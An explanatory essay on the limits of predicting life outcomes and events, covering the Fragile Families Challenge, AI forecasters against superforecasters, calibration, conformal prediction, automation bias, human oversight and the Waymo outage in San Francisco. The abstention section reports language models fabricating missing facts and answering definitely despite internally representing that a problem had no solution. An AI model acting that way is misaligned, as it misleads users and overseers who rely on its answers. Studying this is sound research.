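In 2017 sociologists ran a contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, to find out how well anyone could predict individual lives. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. The contest used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the families at the child's birth and at ages one, three, five and nine. They had also visited homes, tested the children's vocabulary and questioned their teachers. This gave contestants 12,942 variables about 4,242 families.

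The researchers had visited the families again when the children were 15 but had not yet released the results. They picked six outcomes: the child's school grades, the child's grit, the household's material hardship, whether the household had faced eviction, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had joined a job training scheme. Contestants received these outcomes for half the families and had to predict them for the other half. 160 teams submitted valid predictions, and many used machine learning.

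The organisers scored each entry by

*R*<sup>2</sup> = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error from guessing the average for everyone).

A perfect entry scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because the scores are based on squared errors, a score of 0.2 means the typical error is only 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. If guessing the average misses a child's grades by 0.65 points, the best entry misses by about 0.58.

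If a program's probabilities are right on average, a score of 0.05 for a yes-or-no outcome such as eviction means that it gave the families who lost their homes an average probability five percentage points higher than it gave the families who kept theirs. If 6% of families face eviction (an invented figure), those averages are about 11% and 6%. A charity could use such a program to decide whom to visit first, but a landlord who refused every family with a high predicted risk would mostly be refusing good tenants.

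Complex methods improved predictions very little. The organisers' benchmark used four facts: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and the outcome, or a close proxy, when the child was nine. The best entries were only slightly better than this benchmark, and many were worse. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and every team predicted poorly for the same few families.

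With so many teams, it is hard to blame the result on one group's poor technique. But the teams all used the same data, and Salganik and colleagues say that predictability may differ for other outcomes, populations and time spans. The researchers also didn't ask social workers who knew the families to compete, so the contest doesn't show whether a person would have done better.

### Why the predictions failed

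For *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades the winning program had predicted badly. To keep the interviews fair, the interviewers didn't know the children's grades.

Lundberg and colleagues divide the error in any prediction into two parts. Suppose 100 children have identical records, and half later earn a grade average of 2.5 and half 3.5. As with Recht's 100 prisoners, the best prediction from the records is the average, here 3.0. That leaves an average squared error of 0.25, which they call irreducible error. If a program predicts 3.2 because it has learned the wrong average, it adds 0.2<sup>2</sup>, or 0.04, of learning error.

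Irreducible error had several sources. A girl called Bella had a happy childhood until her father died, after the last interview the program could use. The program predicted a grade average of 3.15 for a boy called Charles, but he got 1.75 in the term that counted because he was attending an online school from the basement and playing video games there. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered. Other facts existed early enough to be used, but nobody had recorded them, such as the elderly neighbour who got a girl called Lola ready for school every morning. Some survey answers were also too coarse. Hennessey answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available, but they fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out.

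More questions might have revealed Lola's neighbour, but they would also have made the model harder to train. A model that considers 1,000 facts and every pair of them has 500,500 numbers to estimate, and the teams had grades for only 2,121 children. Adding facts about each child therefore reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error, while adding children reduces only learning error. Lundberg and colleagues expect life outcomes to stay hard to predict from surveys, except over very short periods or where an earlier result is a good guide to the next one.

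*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) objects to treating any error as fixed, since researchers are rapidly eliminating some error that used to look irreducible. A 2024 Danish study gives this some support. Germans Savcisens and his team trained a network similar to a language model on official records covering about six million people, and it predicted deaths over the following four years better than life tables did. But Lundberg and colleagues already define irreducible error relative to the facts in use, so both sides can agree that the facts in a given file limit how accurate a prediction can be, whether a program or a parole officer makes it.

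### Planners and local knowledge

Sunstein compares this problem with central planning. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner could run an economy well, because the knowledge needed is scattered among millions of people and changes daily. For example, a warehouse foreman knows that one of his lorries will be half empty tomorrow, but a central planner doesn't. Sunstein thinks algorithms have similar trouble predicting events that depend on how people influence one another, timing, mood, hidden opinions or sudden shocks. Revolutions involve all of these. People who oppose a government may keep quiet until they see others protesting, so even a perfect record of their public statements is not enough to predict when they will act.

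He attributes these failures to missing data and leaves open how much of the gap additional data could close. His comparison doesn't favour human officials, either. Hayek objected to planning by very clever people, and his remedy was to let those with local knowledge act on it. A welfare office might follow his advice by having caseworkers report facts that the forms leave out, whether an official or an automated system then makes the decision.

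### AI forecasters catch up

Public events leave far more evidence than Charles's basement did, and programs have recently become much better at predicting them. These programs use large language models to search for news, estimate how often similar events have happened, and give a probability. Their developers test them on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter.

ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Its original measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In the early results that *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites, superforecasters scored 0.096, the general public 0.121, and the best models 0.122, even when the models could see the crowd's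 forecast on some questions. By November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting program, claimed that the program's performance was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', though it also called ForecastBench relatively easy.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on that test. The test combines dataset questions, about how a published series such as a share price will move, with market questions, which come from betting and forecasting sites and more often require judgment about one-off events. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions too, the first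 time an AI system had done so.

The scores now use an index on which 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect, according to Epoch AI. Superforecasters still led on market questions in March, by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. Their median was still first over all questions in July, at 69.3, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. Matching the best people still leaves a lot of error, since a score of 69.3 corresponds to a typical miss of about 31 percentage points, compared with 50 for someone who always says 50%.

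In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. The superforecasters answered their questions only once, in July 2024, and worked largely alone, whereas they normally work in teams and keep updating their forecasts. The institute has to adjust statistically for the difference between their questions and today's, and it admits that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

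The other complaint is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on market questions, so a program can score well by copying it. According to *The copier line*, an analysis from August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it. A program that copies the price relies on the judgment of the traders who set it, so it would be little use to a bank with a question that nobody trades on.

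Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs a more direct comparison, in which professionals and programs answer the same questions without seeing each other's answers. In spring 2026 a team of ten professionals faced a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the scoring rule. For an event that happens, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

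If the bots gave a 60% chance to something that happened and the professionals gave it 80%, the bots score −29. The last column below converts each average score into the probability the bots would have given such an event if the professionals had given it 80%.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval | Equivalent when the professionals say 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 71% |
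| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 73% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 67% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 79% |

The professionals won again in 2026, but by so little that luck could explain it. They did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won by larger margins on the rest. The bots were slightly ahead on numerical questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

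Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest, on 5 September 2026, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies compares such results to exhibition matches.

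In 2024 and 2025, professionals predicted public events a few months away much better than programs did on the same questions, so the programs' weakness lay largely in their method. This doesn't apply to Bella or Charles. An AI forecaster gains its advantage by reading quickly and widely, as one program did when it worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic, but nobody had published anything about the basement for a program to read.

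### What the tournaments leave out

Forecasting contests reveal little about how well forecasters predict rare disasters. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening. A forecaster who correctly says 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, and one who says it is impossible has an expected score of 0.0100. The difference is 1/250 of the gap between superforecasters and the public in the early ForecastBench results. Metaculus's logarithmic rule would give the second forecaster a very bad score if a disaster happened, but there is a 37% chance that none would happen in 99 independent questions of this kind. A program could therefore be near the top of every leaderboard and still be useless for estimating the danger that matters most to a flood-prone town or a bank.

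Most contest questions are also about what will happen, while someone making a decision needs to know what will happen if she chooses one option over another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Even a correct answer may mislead, because it may not show what the decision would change. Towns with flood walls probably flood more often than towns without, since towns on dangerous rivers build walls, but a council needs to know how building one would change its town's risk. The institute's researchers are studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times.

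Longer forecasts are also largely untested, because scoring them would take decades. In the fast-changing field of AI, top forecasters, both human and AI, have repeatedly underestimated progress, perhaps because they start from how often things happened in the past. Some experts whom Astral Codex Ten consulted see these errors as one run of related misses rather than proof that the method fails for AI.

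Better methods can also run into a limit. According to Hindustan Times, weather forecasts have gained roughly a day of useful range per decade, but atmospheric chaos makes them close to random after about 15 days. If AI forecasters keep improving and then level off at about the same accuracy on some kind of question, that would be better evidence of a limit on prediction than today's errors are.

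### When intuition deserves trust

If a program can't predict an outcome, giving the decision to an experienced person makes sense only in some circumstances. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who admired the intuition of firefighters, had expected to disagree about when it does, but in a joint 2009 paper they agreed on two conditions. The surroundings must be regular enough for the available signs to indicate what will happen, and the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

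Chess masters and nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some of these nurses notice an infection before a blood test detects it. People who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts fail the first condition, because the signs they rely on are too weakly connected to the results. Radiologists may fail the second, because they often don't learn whether a shadow they dismissed was a tumour.

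People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell a story about a doctor in the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid before the symptoms appeared. He felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

Unpredictability tends to weaken the human expert more than the formula, because when outcomes are hard to predict, the useful signs are usually weak and take many cases to detect. Suppose one kind of prisoner reoffends 90% of the time and another 30%. An officer who follows up about seven of each will probably notice the difference. If the rates are 40% and 30%, she needs about 350 of each to tell them apart reliably. She will never remember 700 outcomes accurately, but a program can count them.

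An unfamiliar case fails the second condition by definition, because nobody has practised on it. People can still be useful in such cases. Klein described a fire officer who took his crew into a house to put out what seemed to be a small kitchen fire. The room was hotter and quieter than he expected, so he ordered everyone out, and shortly afterwards the floor collapsed into a burning basement. He couldn't have predicted the basement fire, but he had enough experience of ordinary kitchen fires to know that this wasn't one. This is a single story, and because nobody collects stories about officers who left a burning house for no reason, it doesn't show how often such judgments are right.

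Kahneman and Klein also set conditions for using algorithms. An organisation needs a good list of relevant facts, a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases, and little chance that changing circumstances will make the algorithm obsolete. If circumstances do change, both the algorithm and the person have learned from cases that are out of date.

### What happens when people overrule a system

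Employers and courts have many records of people overruling automated systems. The economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for job applicants at about 130 locations. People often left these low-skilled service jobs within months, so the firms cared about how long new employees stayed. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could ignore the rating.

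Because the locations adopted the test at different times, the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. Employees stayed about 15% longer where managers had the test. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who more often hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available had recruits who left sooner. The researchers found no sign, in the productivity figures they had, that these managers were choosing people who worked faster but left sooner. The study compares managers' average results, so it doesn't show what share of them could beat the test.

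Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated what share of bail judges made better decisions than an algorithm whose recommendations they saw. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of these chose which recommendations to override no better than if they had picked at random. The other tenth made more accurate and fairer decisions than the algorithm.

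The researchers offer suggestive evidence that the better judges used information the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to striking events. A judge overreacts if she jails more people in the weeks after somebody she released commits a violent crime, since that crime is almost no help in predicting what the next defendant will do. In any large group of judges, a few will look excellent by luck, so a court that wants to rely on its best judges should check that they stay ahead in later years.

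Both studies are evidence against a general right to override a formula. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar cases, because most job applicants and defendants resemble earlier ones, and a formula should do best on such familiar cases.

In a field experiment at a car parts retailer, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020) let merchants overrule a program that recommended which products to stock. The overrides reduced profits by about 6% overall, but raised them for products at an early stage of their sales, for which the program had little sales history. The merchants seem to have known things about new parts that the sales records didn't yet show.

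### After a sudden change

Between October 2020 and March 2021, Nikos Bosse and colleagues asked a group of volunteers, some of them experts, to predict weekly Covid-19 cases and deaths in Germany and Poland, and compared their predictions with those of a combination of epidemiological models. Two weeks ahead, the volunteers predicted cases better than the models did, but deaths less well. Case numbers depended on new restrictions, holidays and changes in testing, which people could read about. Deaths followed cases after a fairly steady delay, which is easier to model. The results fit Gigerenzer's principle, but they cover only one epidemic and models that could not take news reports into account.

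The evidence about how today's AI forecasters handle surprises is mostly anecdotal. Good Judgment says that when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted to imply that American interest rates would stop rising, while superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. It argues that a program that follows the markets would have shifted with them. It also cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system predicted interest rate decisions as well as the markets did, but no better.

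On two Metaculus questions, however, the bots forecast better than the professionals. After China's youth unemployment jumped sharply in July, the professionals expected the usual seasonal fall, while the bots correctly thought the rise might continue. The professionals also gave a 78% chance that Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl, because he had gone in the two previous years and was close to Donald Trump. The bots gave 20% because they had found no report that he planned to go, and he did not attend.

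Somebody chose each of these examples after the result was known. From a few hundred questions, anyone could pick a dozen in which people predicted better than programs and a dozen in which they didn't.

### A fair test on unfamiliar cases

To find out whether people or systems err less in unfamiliar cases, researchers would have to choose the cases beforehand, have both sides decide the same ones, and score the decisions against what happened. For example, a bank could set a rule in January that the test will include every kind of payment introduced that year, for its first month, and all payments made in the month after any change in the law. Clerks and the program would then judge each payment independently, with the same information and a realistic amount of time.

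The bank would also have to let through a sample of small payments, however the program or the clerks judged them, because it can't be sure whether a payment it blocked was a theft. It should add up the losses as well as the errors, because a program that makes fewer mistakes than the clerks could still be the worse choice if it misses the most expensive thefts.

If clerks are wrong 20% of the time and the program 15%, the bank would need about 900 independent judgments from each to detect the difference reliably. Payments that all use the same new trick aren't independent, because a program that misses the trick once will probably miss it every time, so the bank should count them as one surprise. If the program did better than the clerks on 12 of 20 surprises, that would be weak evidence that it errs less, because a fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time.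 Doing better on 15 of 20 would be stronger evidence, since the chance of at least 15 heads is about 2%.

A large card network or retailer might gather data on 20 separate changes within a few years, but a government will never make that many comparable decisions about going to war, so neither its generals nor a program can have a tested record.

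## Whether a system can recognise an unfamiliar case and hand it to a person

Going to war is unfamiliar every time, but most organisations face a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases. If a system can recognise unfamiliar cases, people can separate the two case by case instead of judging a whole field at once. A bank's program, for example, could settle the payments that resemble its records and pass the rest to a clerk, so the bank would not need to decide whether fraud in general is predictable. A system without this ability is risky even in a stable field, because it will treat the rare unfamiliar case like any other.

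Handing unfamiliar cases to a person works only if the system picks out the right cases and the person decides them better than the system would.

### Calibration and the cases a system keeps

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match its results. Of the payments it rates 90% likely to be genuine, for example, about 90% should be genuine. But calibration alone isn't enough to identify which cases to hand to a person. A program that judges 92% of payments correctly could report 92% confidence in every judgment and be perfectly calibrated, leaving the bank unable to tell which payments to check. The program also has to be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right.

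Suppose a program decides 1,000 cases and gets 80 wrong. Its engineers then rank the cases by the program's confidence and keep its decisions on only the top 700.

| The program decides | Its errors | Its error rate | Errors it would have made on the deferred cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 cases | 80 | 8% | None deferred |
| The most confident 700 | 14 | 2% | 66 out of 300, or 22% |

If the program had kept 700 cases at random, it would have made about 56 errors, so most of the reduction in errors comes from the ranking. The engineers can reduce the error rate further by letting the program keep fewer cases, but then the clerk has more to do.

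Deferring the 300 cases replaces the system's 66 errors with any the clerk makes. If she gets 10% of those cases wrong, her 30 errors and the 14 in the remaining cases leave the bank with 44. Under the delegation rule, with each error costing £100 and her time costing £4 a case, deferral pays only if she gets less than 18% of the deferred cases wrong.

Some language models now report their confidence about as well as a person. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. Some questions needed careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. It used the Brier score, on which lower is better. With four options, someone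 who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence should score 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, where lower is better, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The volunteer answered only 70.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but nearly matched its score by being less confident when wrong. The test had only one volunteer and 200 questions, but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be luck.

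### What conformal prediction guarantees

Engineers can use conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, to get a guarantee about errors without trusting a system's stated confidence. The method produces a set of possible answers that includes the true one with a probability the engineers choose.

Suppose a bank wants that probability to be 90%. It takes 99 old payments that the program did not train on and measures how badly the true answer for each one fitted the program's prediction. It sorts these misfit scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as its limit. For a new payment, the program lists every answer whose misfit score is within the limit. If the new payment comes from the same source as the old ones, the score of its true answer is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places among theirs. In 90 of those places it is within the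 limit. With *n* old cases and an accepted failure rate of α, the bank takes the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and then

P(the true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

The list for a payment may contain "genuine", "theft", both or neither. A sensible rule is to let the program act when the list has one answer and hand the payment to a person otherwise. The guarantee holds even for a bad program, which will list both answers more often.

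But the guarantee covers the average over all cases, including the deferred ones. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the program lists both answers 500 times and one answer 500 times. A list of both can't be wrong, so all 100 permitted failures could be among the single answers. The program could therefore be wrong in 20% of the cases it decided and still meet the 90% guarantee.

The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the old ones. If thieves invent a new trick, the misfit scores of their payments no longer come from the same source as the 99, and the true answer may be missing far more than 10% of the time. The bank may not find out for weeks, because it has to wait for customers to complain.

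*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that such a shift voids the guarantee of its method for adjusting a language model's confidence. The method still helped when researchers fitted it on some languages and tested it on others, though that improvement was not guaranteed. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's raw probabilities.

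### Do language models know when not to answer?

A language model can abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that they should not have answered definitely. One question gives a dog's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, without mentioning its weight. The researchers also took ordinary maths and science problems and deleted the facts needed to solve them.

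Most models often answered anyway, and larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Models further trained to reason step by step abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often made up the missing facts. Some included doubts in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models represented internally that a problem had no solution, but their answers didn't state this.

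Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that models guess partly because of how developers reward them. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model raises its average score by guessing, even with a 1% chance of being right. If a wrong answer instead loses *k* points, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 90% for a penalty of nine.

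Their models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones do much better on a related test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* asks 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for abstaining, and totals are scaled from −100 to 100. When the company published the test in November 2025, the best score was 4.8 and only three models were above zero. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 44.

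Part of this progress comes from models knowing more facts, and some still guess when they don't know the answer. GPT-5.5, an earlier leader, answered 57% of the questions correctly, the highest share at the time, but Artificial Analysis gave it a total score of only 20. That score implies it answered about 37% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 6%.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, producing *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Two of the leading models behave very differently on this version. The figures below, per 1,000 questions, are calculated from the published scores.

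| | Right | Wrong | Declined or only partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 585 | about 45 | about 370 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about 680 | about 220 | about 100 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives more right answers, but about a quarter of its answers are wrong, compared with one in fourteen for Gemini 4 Carbon. If right answers cause no loss, an organisation should prefer Gemini 4 Carbon when a wrong answer causes more than about one and a half times as much loss as passing the question to a person.

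The company also reports how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, on the questions it doesn't get right. The lowest rate at the launch was 28% (Artificial Analysis, 2025), and the lowest on the new version is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. This rate is a poor guide by itself, since a model could reach zero by declining every question.

These results show that developers can train models to abstain much more often than the models of 2025 did. But AA-Omniscience tests gaps in a model's knowledge of settled facts. A model that abstains when it can't recall a court ruling may still fail to flag a customer's situation that no court has considered.

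### Confidence when conditions change

A case can be uncertain because it is ambiguous or because it is unfamiliar. Ordinary confidence scores work well for ambiguous cases, such as a smudged digit that might be a 3 or an 8. But if a program has to classify an unfamiliar species of mushroom, it may still give "edible" a high confidence score.

Harris, Capiola and colleagues explain in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* that most image classifiers are built on the assumption that every category they will meet was in their training data. To catch the exceptions, engineers can add a second score that measures how far an image is from anything in the training data, and have the program report low confidence when that distance is large. This works only if the score measures the differences that matter. When a swindler talks a customer into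 a payment, for example, the amount, the shop and the card may all look normal, so a score based on them could miss the fraud.

Engineers can also correct a model that is generally too sure of itself by lowering all its probabilities according to a formula fitted to past answers, but the formula may not suit new conditions either. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tested such methods on Mistral-7B, a small language model, and found that overconfidence was the main failure on questions unlike those used for training. *CALIBER* (2026) describes training models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning about a problem. Models trained this way on maths problems were also better calibrated on science and trivia questions, but the researchers write that calibration on unfamiliar material "remains challenging". Both studies used models much smaller than the best current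 ones, which may have less of this problem.

An AI agent needs to flag uncertainty early as well as accurately. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) cites research that found agents overconfident, and a report that signs of uncertainty predicted the result only when a task was nearly complete. Claude Code asks for clarification more often on complex tasks, which is encouraging, but flagging uncertainty is of limited use if the agent has already acted, for example by e-mailing 40 customers.

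### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes what happens to the person who receives the difficult cases. She observed that designers automate chemical plants and similar processes because they think operators are unreliable, but leave the operators to do whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate.

The operator then has to take over at a critical moment with little recent practice, because the machine does the routine work that used to keep her skills up. She also knows less about the current state of the plant than if she had been running it herself. People are bad at watching for rare faults, since their attention fades within about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

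The bank's clerk faces a mild version of this. Suppose the 700 cases that the program keeps used to take her two minutes each, and the 300 it defers take ten. The program removes 70% of her cases but only 32% of her work, because 3,000 of the original 4,400 minutes remain. She used to recognise odd payments by comparing them with ordinary ones, but after a year of only difficult cases she may have forgotten what an ordinary payment looks like.

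An organisation can counter this by leaving some ordinary cases with its staff. If the clerk also decides 50 of the program's 700 cases, this takes her another 100 minutes and keeps her in practice. Airlines go further and have pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators, but pilots can rehearse only the emergencies that someone has imagined, such as an engine failure.

### Automation bias

People who work with an automated system tend to accept its output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that usually alerted them when something needed attention. When the computer gave no alert for an event, those students noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the computer.

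Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the rating was correct, the most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time and the least experienced about 80%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to about 46% and 20%.

A system that defers can avoid some of this by not showing the person its own guess, but it can't do that for the cases it decides itself. The 14 errors among the program's 700 confident decisions never reach the clerk, and she has less reason to look for them if the program is generally good.

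Clearly marking a system's uncertain answers, and explaining the uncertainty well, may not lead people to make better decisions. Harris and colleagues gave 130 online workers 18 seconds to check a program's labels on 15 pictures. Five labels were wrong, and a yellow border marked each of them as a low-confidence answer. For some participants the wrong labels were on cats and dogs, and for others on squirrels and other animals that the program had not been trained to recognise. People in the second group said they understood better how the program worked, and they corrected labels faster. The researchers had expected them to correct more errors too, but they corrected fewer. The task was rushed and artificial, so the result may not apply to someone with more time, such as a doctor reviewing a case.

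### Does adding a person help?

Many laws try to make automated decisions safe by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 such policies in a 2022 article. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies rely on, since the evidence shows that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Requiring oversight may make matters worse, because it lets an agency adopt a faulty system and blame the employee who approved its output.

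Green proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that using one is appropriate at all and give evidence that the planned oversight works. He also proposed that the public should be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead. Canada's directive requires a person to make the final decision at its two highest levels, and under his proposal that requirement would need such evidence. A defender of the directive could answer that the person is there partly to take responsibility and hear an explanation, which matters even if she is no more accurate than the algorithm. That is a good reason to have an official people can complain to, but it is not a reason to count her as a safeguard against error.

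The largest review of the evidence, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone in 2024, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely results are spread.

Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to decide something, such as whether a review was fake. They did slightly better when the task was to create something, such as a text or picture, though that gain could have been chance. Adding the AI improved results where people outperformed it, but adding a person made results worse where the AI was better. People who were good at a task may also have been better at knowing when to ignore the machine.

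In nearly all these experiments, the AI made a suggestion for every case and the person made the final decision. The review is therefore strong evidence against having a person approve each decision of a system that performs better than the person, but weak evidence about deferral, in which the system decides most cases alone. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, before the latest models.

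More recent theoretical work considers how much checking a system needs. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives a formula for the smallest share of outputs that a reviewer must check. If the system is right in a share *s* of cases, the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors she sees, and the organisation wants a share *q* of its final results to be right, she must check at least

(*q* − *s*) / ((1 − *s*) × *c*).

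If a system is right 55% of the time and a reviewer catches 65% of the errors in the outputs she checks, she has to check about 85% of all outputs to raise accuracy to 80%. For the program that is right in 920 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors can't raise accuracy to 98% even by checking everything, because she will miss 24 errors and the target allows only 20.

The formula treats all outputs alike, so it also shows how much a good confidence ranking helps. The program's 300 least confident cases contain 66 errors, and a reviewer who checks them all catches about 46. She would have to check about 825 cases at random to catch as many.

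Azevedo, an independent researcher whose evidence comes from mathematics and simulations, also warns about "masking". If the system's error rate rises from 8% to 15% and a reviewer checks everything, the error rate of the final results rises only from 2.4% to 4.5%. A manager who sees only the final results may think little has changed when the system is making nearly twice as many mistakes. An organisation therefore has to record the system's decisions before anyone corrects them.

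### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A person who can decide one difficult case well may be unable to decide 500 at once. A fire at an electricity substation in San Francisco tested this on a large scale when it cut power to nearly a third of the city and traffic lights went out.

Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but that a surge of requests created a backlog and the delays added to the congestion.

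Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had little trouble in the first hours. Requests rose well above their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5.55. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help, although the company says not all of these were at dark signals. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself.

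The remaining stops did the most visible harm. The county transport authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, and that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. (It also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but the filing counts stops, and one car can stop several times.)

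A made-up example shows how a system that normally copes can fail so quickly. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of asking for help in any minute, and the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If the cars ask independently, about ten requests arrive each minute, and more than 20 arrive in fewer than one minute in 500. Then the lights go out, and the chance rises to 6% for every car at once. After five minutes, more than 170 cars are waiting, even though a waiting car doesn't ask again, and the last of them will wait over eight minutes. The average was predictable only while the cars asked independently, as with houses in a city fire.

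The delegation rule treats the harm from passing on a case as fixed. In San Francisco it depended on how many other cars were requesting help at the same moment. Caution was reasonable for a single car, because waiting ten seconds at a junction does no harm, but hundreds of equally cautious cars jammed the streets. A post from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, points out that the cars also blocked one another. Staff may therefore have had to free particular cars first, which is hard if they treat each request separately.

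Simultaneous deferrals may not fully explain the disruption. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, which could have cut the cars off from staff. But Waymo blames slow responses to a surge of requests. According to Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an outside expert on driverless cars, called the disruption an "operational management failure" and didn't think the cars' software had failed.

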